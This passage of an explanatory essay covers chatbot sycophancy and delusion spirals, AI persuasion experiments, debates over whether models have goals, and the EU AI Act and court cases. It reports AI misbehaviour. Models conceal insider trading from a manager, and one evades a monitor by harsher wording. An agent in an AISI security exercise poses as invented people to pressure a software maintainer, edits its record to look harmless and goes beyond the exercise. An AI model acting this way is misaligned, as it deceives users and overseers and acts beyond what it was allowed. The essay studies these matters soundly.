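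4. The user revises her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. She assumes that the chatbot always picks facts at random and reports them truthfully, so each reply multiplies the odds of the view it favours by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if, within 100 rounds, she becomes at least 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous. Starting from 50%, she needs 12 more replies on the wrong side than on the right one, since 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130.

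The effect of the replies compounds. One reply suggesting that vaccines are dangerous raises a user's confidence in this claim from 50% to 60%. She is then more likely to make the claim herself in the next round, and a sycophantic chatbot will support her again. She might equally well spiral towards the truth, as many simulated users did.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare when π was 0, significantly more common when π was only 0.1, and happened half the time when π was 1. When π was 1, the replies had nothing to do with vaccines, so her early opinions determined what she ended up believing. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of her opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one at every value of π above 0.

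### True statements and warned users

Developers can make a chatbot invent fewer facts by having it draw on reliable sources. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a sycophantic chatbot that had to report one of the two true facts but could choose which. Spirals were less common, but they still increased with π.

This follows from the model's probabilities. Suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic and each of the two facts it can choose from has a 60% chance of favouring the true view, that vaccines are safe. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot can support her unless both facts favour safety, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). It therefore reports a true fact that supports the false view in 64% of such rounds, compared with 40% if it chose at random. If she says that vaccines are safe, it reports a fact against safety only when both facts point that way, which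 happens 16% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% confident of the false view, she will on average hear more evidence for it than against it, and the conversation will tend to move her further from the truth.

Warning the user also helped. The researchers simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often, and who tried to infer this from its replies while learning about vaccines. She had far fewer catastrophic spirals, but with a chatbot that could make things up, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the chatbot agreed so constantly that she noticed and stopped relying on its replies.

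A chatbot that only selected true facts misled warned users more than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. True facts also carry some information even if the user knows exactly how the chatbot selects them. Suppose she knows that it always looks for facts that support her view and never lies. If she believes vaccines are dangerous, it finds support in 84% of rounds if she is right and 64% if she is wrong, so a supporting fact should multiply her odds by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, instead of 1.5. She should give a fact against her view more weight than usual, because the chatbot reports one only when it has found nothing that supports her. The ten agreeing replies in the example should not change the user's belief at all, because the chatbot would have said the same thing whatever the facts were.

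Warned users can still spiral in the model by Chandra and colleagues, but the warning removes most of the danger. Someone who reasons correctly from accurate assumptions will be wrong at most 1% of the time when she is 99% sure. A warned user who starts out 50% sure therefore has at most about a 1 in 99 chance of a catastrophic spiral, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues rightly argue that even a very small increase in the rate would affect many people if a billion used chatbots.

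Warnings may help real people less than they help the simulated user, who cares only about the truth. A real person may enjoy the conversation or have given up a lot for the belief. Eugene Torres, an accountant, believed he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. According to Chandra and colleagues, both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral into delusion.

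Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. This is doubtful for a user who has had no warning, because she reasons flawlessly from a mistaken view of the chatbot. A stubborn person who ignored everything the chatbot said would do better. Their model also leaves out other people, such as a doctor or a sceptical friend, who could interrupt the spiral.

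### A rule for choosing replies

A chatbot that agrees with a user who says vaccines are dangerous would agree just as readily if she said they were safe. It has no goal of convincing her of either claim and does not know which is true. Whatever she ends up believing is a by-product of many separate replies.

The chatbot in this model has a goal in the sense used earlier, because it adjusts its replies towards an outcome, which is to increase her confidence as much as possible. But a cruder rule, such as "report something that favours the side the user has just taken", would have the same effect on her in this model, and a program could follow it without representing anyone's beliefs. A search engine can do something similar by listing pages that match the query. Someone who looks up "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" may not realise that her choice of words has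 slanted the results.

Real chatbots got such a rule, or a tendency that resembles one, partly from training on users' approval. They may also follow another rule that has little to do with pleasing anyone. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of the same 19 people to estimate how much a delusional message from either side raised the chance of more such messages later. The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest overall. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional, while they raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by about half.

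This makes sense because a language model's own replies are part of the text it continues. If its earlier replies described a theory as proven, the most likely next reply will too. The simulated chatbot, by contrast, responded only to the user's latest opinion. So a real chatbot might keep a delusion going even after the user starts to doubt it.

Mehta and colleagues also compared their model with one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and theirs fitted the logs much better. This shows that the chatbot's messages helped to predict what the user would write next, but not that they caused it. The researchers recorded only whether each message endorsed a delusion. If a user's messages became steadily wilder for reasons of her own, the chatbot's replies might reflect details of them that a yes-or-no label misses. The replies would then help to predict her next message without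 having changed her mind. Nobody can settle this by experiment, because trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

### What clinicians report

Newspapers call these cases "AI psychosis". According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, this is not an established diagnosis. Psychosis can involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions, and Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions". The standard psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change despite conflicting evidence. The user in Chandra and colleagues' model is not deluded in this sense, because she would change her mind if she received enough contrary facts. The model may explain how someone becomes sure of a strange idea, but not why she keeps believing it when her family shows her good evidence against it.

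Some psychiatrists doubt that chatbots cause delusions. Moore and colleagues point out that people with psychosis have long built new technology into their beliefs. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. On this view, someone who has delusions about a chatbot would have become ill anyway, and in an earlier period would have had delusions about a radio instead.

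Several published cases are hard to interpret because something other than the chatbot could explain the illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. His doctors attributed his mania to drugs. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already being treated for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at hospital with a fever and confusion after a week without sleep.

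Other people, such as Torres, had no known history of mental illness. But the review *Characterizing the spiral* warns that such histories often come from patients or the press, and that few reported cases include a structured psychiatric assessment. It concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

Vulnerability and influence can both play a part, however. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and fabrications. The earlier arithmetic shows how this could work. If ten agreeing replies each double the odds, someone who starts at 10% ends at 99%, but someone who starts at 0.01% reaches only about 9%. The same replies could therefore leave most users unconvinced but convince the few who were already partly persuaded. A chatbot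 can also worsen an illness it did not cause, for instance by contradicting a doctor.

Mehta and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, and they did not study what happened when chatbots refused or corrected their users. Their study therefore does not show that a chatbot should simply argue with a delusional user.

Nobody knows how common these cases are. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, says clinicians are seeing a minority of users drift towards delusions over days or weeks. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, and some families have sued AI companies. Moore and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients a chatbot might have harmed. These counts include only people who came to somebody's attention, so they do not give a rate.

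OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of mental health problems, as Moore and colleagues note. But people who are already ill use chatbots too, so the estimate cannot show how many of them a chatbot harmed. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, by Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), uses the health records of an American medical centre to estimate how common the cases are. This search can find only people who sought treatment and whose clinicians recorded their chatbot use.

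## Chatbots instructed to persuade

The chatbots that encouraged delusions mostly agreed with what their users already thought. A chatbot instructed to persuade argues for a position that someone else has chosen, even to people who reject it. Such a chatbot therefore seems to have a goal, which the earlier programs arguably lacked. Researchers have measured how far these chatbots move people's opinions but disagree about whose goal it is.

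### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular side. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for nine minutes on average.

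A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by an average of 11.8 points. This could mean that most people moved a little or that a few changed sides. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it had a 41% larger effect. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Telling models to reframe the issue in terms of the participant's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the participant's initial opinion, and sometimes to her age and politics, added only about 0.4 of a point.

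Hackenburg and colleagues also selected replies for their effect, much as Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman had selected profiles that passed for human. They trained a second program on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second program picked the one with the highest predicted effect. Picking replies this way added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of models that anyone can download. It raised the effect of one small model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations made no detectable difference.

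The most persuasive methods also made the models produce more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. An automated check, whose ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly well, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But models that made more claims were often less accurate. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

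Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points. Under those conditions the models made about 22 claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong, or six or seven claims. In the average condition they made 5.6 claims per conversation and got 16% wrong, or about one.

The inaccurate claims do not seem to have been especially persuasive. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, although this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims also had no detectable effect beyond adding to the total number of claims. A model may run out of true things to say when someone asks it for more facts. If so, instructing it to persuade can lead it to mislead people even if nobody wants it to.

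### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Several of the same researchers then compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They also held a tournament for 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to take part. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue for and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders in each expert group could win up to £1,000. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

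| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The margin of error on each lead is about 1.5 points either way. The coaching let debaters practise against the chatbot and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they made about 50% more claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

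The chatbots wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers matched the chatbots' speed and reply length to the debaters', the chatbots lost their lead over the coached debaters. Their number of claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Because speed, length and claims all changed together, this result doesn't show which mattered. But differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

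Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their impression that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to one of 18 canvassers from the same firm or to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the researchers' claim that Claude was more than three times as effective is a rough estimate.

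Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants in the political experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would have a more lasting effect.

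### Whose goal it is

The researchers chose every position the chatbots argued for, but that doesn't show that the goal was theirs alone and the chatbots were only instruments, because an instruction can give its recipient a goal as well as express one. A charity chooses the cause for its canvassers, and a canvasser who changes her pitch when it isn't working still has the goal of raising money.

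In the weak sense of "goal", a chatbot has the goal of persuading if it adjusts what it says in order to change the reader's mind. When a second program picks the replies, the system as a whole does this, but the researchers did not change the language model that drafts the replies when they added that program. Whether "the AI" has the goal of persuading can therefore depend on whether the term refers to the whole system or only the language model.

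Unlike an instruction, training on a reward changes the model itself. If developers used rewards to train a model to change opinions, persuasion would be the function of its replies, but not necessarily the model's goal. A trained habit, like GPT-4o's flattery, might continue even after it stopped working. Researchers need an account of what it means for a model to have a goal before they can find out whether it has one.

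### Predicting a model from its beliefs and desires

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) applies Dennett's intentional stance to language models. Programmers already take this stance when they predict what a model will do. For example, if a coding assistant "thinks" a programmer is using a different tool, the programmer can correct it, and this often works.

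Beliefs and desires predict actions only in combination. A dog that wants a sandwich and believes nobody is watching will probably take it. We can usually guess what an animal wants, since most want food, safety and mates, and then infer what it believes from what it does. Smith and colleagues point out that we know neither for a language model, so many combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same output. If a model only converses, we also have no actions to compare with its words.

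Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest testing how behaviour changes when the audience changes. A dog might whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. It may understand what its owner will think, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who has clearly stopped believing it, the simpler explanation is more likely.

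The same doubt arises about trained models. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The monitor did not catch this, but the model may have acquired a habit of harsh description without planning to conceal anything.

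Another, older objection to Dennett comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in an enormous table. We could predict its replies by treating it as intelligent, even though it only looks them up. Defenders of the stance can answer that nobody could build such a table for all but very short conversations.

### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offered a different account in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They argue that a chatbot's instructions describe a character and the language model supplies the character's lines. If the character says it wants something, the want belongs to the character rather than the model. On this account, the chatbots in the persuasion experiments were playing advocates.

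*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison with an actor. A man who convincingly betrays his friends on stage has not shown us what he wants or how he behaves at home. Summerfield and Hackenburg worked on both this paper and the two persuasion studies.

Some models seem to treat their instructions as fiction. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from a widely used honesty test, in which it is a secret agent hiding a possible security breach from the president. Gemini lied to him, but it also described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist might. When the researchers told it that it could stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to describing itself as Google's model. But when they told it that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They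 think the Qwen prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself.

One objection is that a theatre audience knows it is watching a play. The people in the persuasion experiments were giving their real opinions, which moved by about 13 points. If the chatbot was playing an advocate, it may not have been lying, but people's beliefs changed all the same. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds themselves warned that a character can do real damage if the model playing it can act in the world.

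The comparison also assumes an actor with opinions of his own, distinct from the character's. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that "pretending" makes sense for a system with no identity of its own. But if a model has no opinions or wishes apart from those of its characters, it is hard to see what "only playing them" means.

The philosopher Keith Frankish is puzzled by how chatbots fit the intentional stance. In conversation, a chatbot can appear to have views on almost anything and to care about the user's problems, but it does nothing about them outside the conversation. Frankish suggests that its only aim is to play the "chat game" by making suitable replies. On this view, a chatbot told to argue for a policy writes what someone trying to change a person's mind would write, without trying to persuade anyone itself. This is plausible for a program that only chats, but less so for one that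 can also send messages and edit files, because such a program can act on what it says.

### Lessons from apes that signed

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on deceptive AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers took this as a new phrase, but they had no estimate of how often apt combinations would occur by chance.

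The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. He later analysed recordings of Nim's sessions and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and mostly repeated his request for an orange. Nim may have learned only that food would arrive if he kept signing.

According to Summerfield and colleagues, research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, has some of the same weaknesses. In one well-known example, GPT-4 reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep machines out, and pretended to be blind. People who retell this often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Other experiments give a model two conflicting instructions and find that it sometimes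 follows the more sinister one. A model might be just as inconsistent if it were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better, but that would not be alarming.

These criticisms do not show that models lack goals, and the researchers say they take the risk seriously. They ask for evidence that could distinguish a goal from an ordinary response to instructions, such as a comparison with a harmless version of the same task.

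### Where a deceptive strategy comes from

In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026) ran comparisons of this kind. The paper starts with a program that uses two coin tosses. One determines whether the program states that it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it states that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the output includes both an illegal trade and a plan to hide it. The output looks deceitful even though the program has no reason for hiding anything.

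Shkolnikov argues that researchers have to rule out four mistakes before attributing a deceptive aim to a model, and tests for each mistake with the models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6.

A model may not have settled on an answer before giving it. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so the models could not have chosen differently in different runs. Yet when Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, their answers varied across all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, they gave it about 99.9% of the probability. A model that names two different options at two points in a game may therefore not have lied about either.

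Random sampling sometimes makes a model give a false answer even though it assigned the true one a higher probability, so the output alone does not show which answer the model rated as more probable.

A model may prefer a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. To test this, Shkolnikov adapted an earlier experiment in which a model plays a trading program that has acted on an insider's tip. The program's manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. The models favoured concealment more when Amy did not already know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. Whether Amy could be misled therefore affected what the models preferred to tell her. The size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording, and with one type of wording it was only 1 point for Qwen.

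A model's deceptive strategy or objective can come from its prompt. Shkolnikov gave Alpha the objective of keeping its gains and a reason to hide the tip. In another version, the prompt also told Alpha to say that the trade came from public analysis. Adding this instruction raised the rate of concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving only the objective and the reason.

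In a further result that Shkolnikov calls exploratory, telling Alpha to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when concealing the tip would lose money. This suggests that the models were not simply pursuing Alpha's objective. They may have been imitating how ruthless traders usually behave.

Shkolnikov concludes that even good evidence of a deceptive mechanism does not show that the objective behind it is the model's own. The prompt may have supplied the objective, the model may have learned it from its training text, or the surrounding software may have kept the model working towards it. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that rules out all three possibilities.

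This requirement may be too strict. People get many of their objectives from their parents and employers, and we still say the objectives are theirs. Shkolnikov is willing to credit bacteria with agency, although natural selection gave them their objectives. If so, an objective that a model got from training could still be the model's own. It is more useful to ask how the objective works now. Shkolnikov suggests testing this by removing the surrounding software or changing the prompt. If the model then stops pursuing the objective, the objective came from outside the model.

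### An agent that pressed a software maintainer

The persuasion studies came partly from staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes deception that nobody had asked for. AISI had given agents (models that can use software and work through many steps on their own) a difficult computer-security exercise, which it ran 122 times with seven models. The agents had internet access, and their developers' filters against dangerous activity were off.

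In 10 of the runs, agents did things outside the exercise that affected, or could have affected, real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

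This is better evidence of a goal than the secret agent's lie to the president, because the maintainer was a real person outside any story and the AI agent took actions as well as writing text. It also changed its approach when someone became suspicious, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit. Smith and colleagues look for the same kind of change in the dog at the door. In 2025 they thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically outside artificial tests.

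AISI had set the exercise, and its report says that the agent did all this to complete it, so the behaviour does not show that the agent had a goal of its own. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to believe that they could succeed only by going beyond the exercise, but agents also went beyond it in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI found mixed evidence about whether the agent thought that the people were real. Most of the 19 actions came from one line of activity by one agent, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Summerfield and colleagues would also want to know how agents behave on an equally hard but benign task.

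The incident also doesn't show where the strategy came from. No one had told the agent to deceive, whereas Shkolnikov's models concealed much more once the prompt explained how. But the agent could have learned the method from its training text, since people have written a great deal about inventing identities and pressuring strangers. It had a goal in the same sense as a canvasser, because it kept adjusting its actions to achieve a result that someone else had set.

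### What a goal adds

A chatbot instructed to persuade pushes all its users towards the same position, whereas users of an agreeable chatbot end up with beliefs that depend on the ones they started with. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

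However, the individual arguments do not need a goal behind them to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims explained most of the chatbots' advantage over people. A chatbot that gave 37 claims on one side of a question without being instructed to persuade would probably have had a similar effect. The instruction ensured that the chatbots kept making claims and that all the claims favoured the same side. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues detected no change in attitudes when chatbots had no such instruction, though other studies cited by Hackenburg and colleagues have found that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift political views.

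A system with a goal can also respond to the particular reader. A chatbot can answer an objection that a written message does not address, which may partly explain why conversations persuade people more than written messages do. But conversations also contain more words and claims, and chatbots were only slightly more persuasive when they had information about the participant in advance. So far, the experiments give only weak evidence that adapting to readers accounts for much of the chatbots' success.

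The larger difference appears when an attempt fails. After Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find *Varghese*, ChatGPT did nothing to defend the case until Schwartz asked about it. The agent in AISI's test met resistance from a maintainer and tried to get round it. Correcting the cause will usually stop a false belief that is a side effect of how a program works, but a system working towards a result may look for another route when one is closed. Testers therefore have to decide in advance what such a system will be able to reach, as AISI now plans to do. This is necessary even if the goal is entirely someone else's, because an agent can pursue it just as persistently.

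## Laws that look at effects

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some AI systems that distort people's decisions, even if nobody intended the distortion. An authority applying this ban may not have to decide whether a chatbot has goals of its own. Judges in North America have applied older law on defamation, careless advice and defective products to generated text, and the program's state of mind has hardly mattered in those cases either.

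### What the AI Act forbids

The ban is in point (1)(a) of the EU AI Act's *Article 5*. It applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban therefore binds the companies that develop systems ("providers") and the organisations that use them ("deployers").
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
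3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

A false belief alone does not trigger the ban. A user who believes a chatbot's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia is unlikely to suffer significant harm as a result. People in the autocomplete experiments changed their views on the death penalty but made no decision that hurt anyone. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

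### A purpose that nobody had

"Purposefully" suggests that someone must have a purpose, but a technique can have an effect that no one intended. The two can be reconciled if someone must use the technique on purpose but no one has to intend its effect. Suppose a company designs a companion chatbot to make users feel guilty about logging off, and some of them start missing medical appointments to stay with it. The company used guilt on purpose, though it did not want anyone to miss an appointment. On this reading, the ban would not cover a chatbot that had learned to use guilt from its training without anyone wanting it to.

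The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret the Act's ban on manipulative techniques as also covering systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The Commission counts techniques as purposefully manipulative if they are designed to undermine people's free choices or "objectively aim" to do so. A system might learn to manipulate from examples in its training text, a possibility for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, or because human raters rate manipulative replies highly. The Commission treats deceptive techniques in the same way. It adds that the provider, the deployer or the system itself may have the objective of distorting behaviour, which comes close to the functional accounts of manipulation.

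One of the Commission's examples is a company's chatbot for healthy living. If the chatbot urges users to exercise hard without resting or drinking water, and some could foreseeably follow the advice and have a heart attack, the ban can apply even though the company did not intend the harm.

The drafting history gives some support to both readings. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques that a system used "in order to" distort behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. The final text also replaced "in order to" with "the objective, or the effect", which favours the Commission's reading. But the lawmakers also added the word "purposefully", which they presumably intended to have some effect.

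The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. Likewise, a chatbot that happens to state falsehoods may not count as using deceptive techniques if, for example, its provider has warned users about errors, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health, education and elections. ChatGPT's invention of *Varghese* would probably fall under this exception, although a court might regard legal research as sensitive too.

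These exceptions make the definition of manipulation depend partly on how careful the provider was. Suppose two companies release chatbots that are equally likely to flatter someone into giving up her medication. One company tested for flattery and added safeguards that failed, and the other did nothing. The Commission could find that only the second company's chatbot uses manipulative techniques, though a user could not tell the two chatbots apart. This is a reasonable test of negligence, but it is a strange way to decide what a chatbot did to its user.

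*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a similar test to the Act itself. From December 2026, it bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. A provider that did not intend such output still breaks the law if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation leaves point (1)(a) unchanged. A company could therefore argue that lawmakers cover unintended output when they want to, and that the word "purposefully" in point (1)(a) means they did not want to there. The Commission could reply that the words "or the effect" already cover unintended output.

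In *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say.

### How much harm, and who enforces the ban

The Act does not define "significant harm". The European Commission understands it as a serious effect on someone's physical or mental health, finances or property. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Serious injury and encouragement to self-harm count as significant, but bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not. An authority can act before the harm happens if it is reasonably likely.

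The cases of delusion would be hard to judge under this standard. Psychological harm can qualify, and the Commission notes that it may build up slowly. But the Commission excludes harm from causes outside the system that the provider could not reasonably foresee, such as events in a user's private life. A company could blame a user's earlier illness, and researchers have not yet established that a chatbot caused any of the reported delusions. However, the authority would need to show only a plausible causal link, which is easier than proving causation.

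Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches. This test could miss a chatbot like those in Williams, Carroll and colleagues' simulations, which learned to manipulate only the 2% of users who rewarded it. The Commission therefore allows authorities to consider particular individuals when a system tailors its influence to them.

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because the penalty is so heavy. Authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

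The ban has applied since February 2025, but there seems to be no public record of a fine under point (1)(a). Each member state has its own enforcement authority, and researchers cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warn that this may make enforcement uneven. The Commission has meanwhile used other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) mentions a formal investigation that the Commission opened in January 2026 as part of its scrutiny of generative AI.

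### Three disputes in North America

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia state court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation over an accusation that ChatGPT invented. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. It replied that the group was accusing Walters of embezzling its money, although the real lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl soon established that this was false and never published it.

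Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, each sufficient on its own. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings about mistakes, and the program had told him it could not open the link he gave it. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. The judge rejected the argument that releasing a program known to make mistakes is careless in itself, and she took into account OpenAI's efforts to reduce them. As a public figure, Walters would also have had to show that OpenAI knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Finally, he admitted that he had lost nothing because of the accusation.

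What a reasonable reader would believe can differ from what an actual reader believes. Schwartz, for example, saw a similar warning and believed ChatGPT anyway. What counts as reasonable can also change. If people come to rely on chatbots as they rely on encyclopedias, it may become reasonable to take an answer as fact despite a general warning on the screen.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a reader who did believe a chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Air Canada refused him the discount, and he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

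The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a claimant must show that the other party owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them false or misleading information, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. Moffatt did not have to show that anyone intended to mislead him. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, and Air Canada said it would comply.

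Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the program may well have followed a script, like ELIZA. The result would have been the same whether or not it did, because the airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares. This makes the reply an easy example of what Nickel calls proxy speech. ChatGPT's maker, by contrast, had no such connection to the airline cases that Schwartz asked about.

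Character Technologies runs an app on which people chat with fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the app for months, died by suicide in 2024. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

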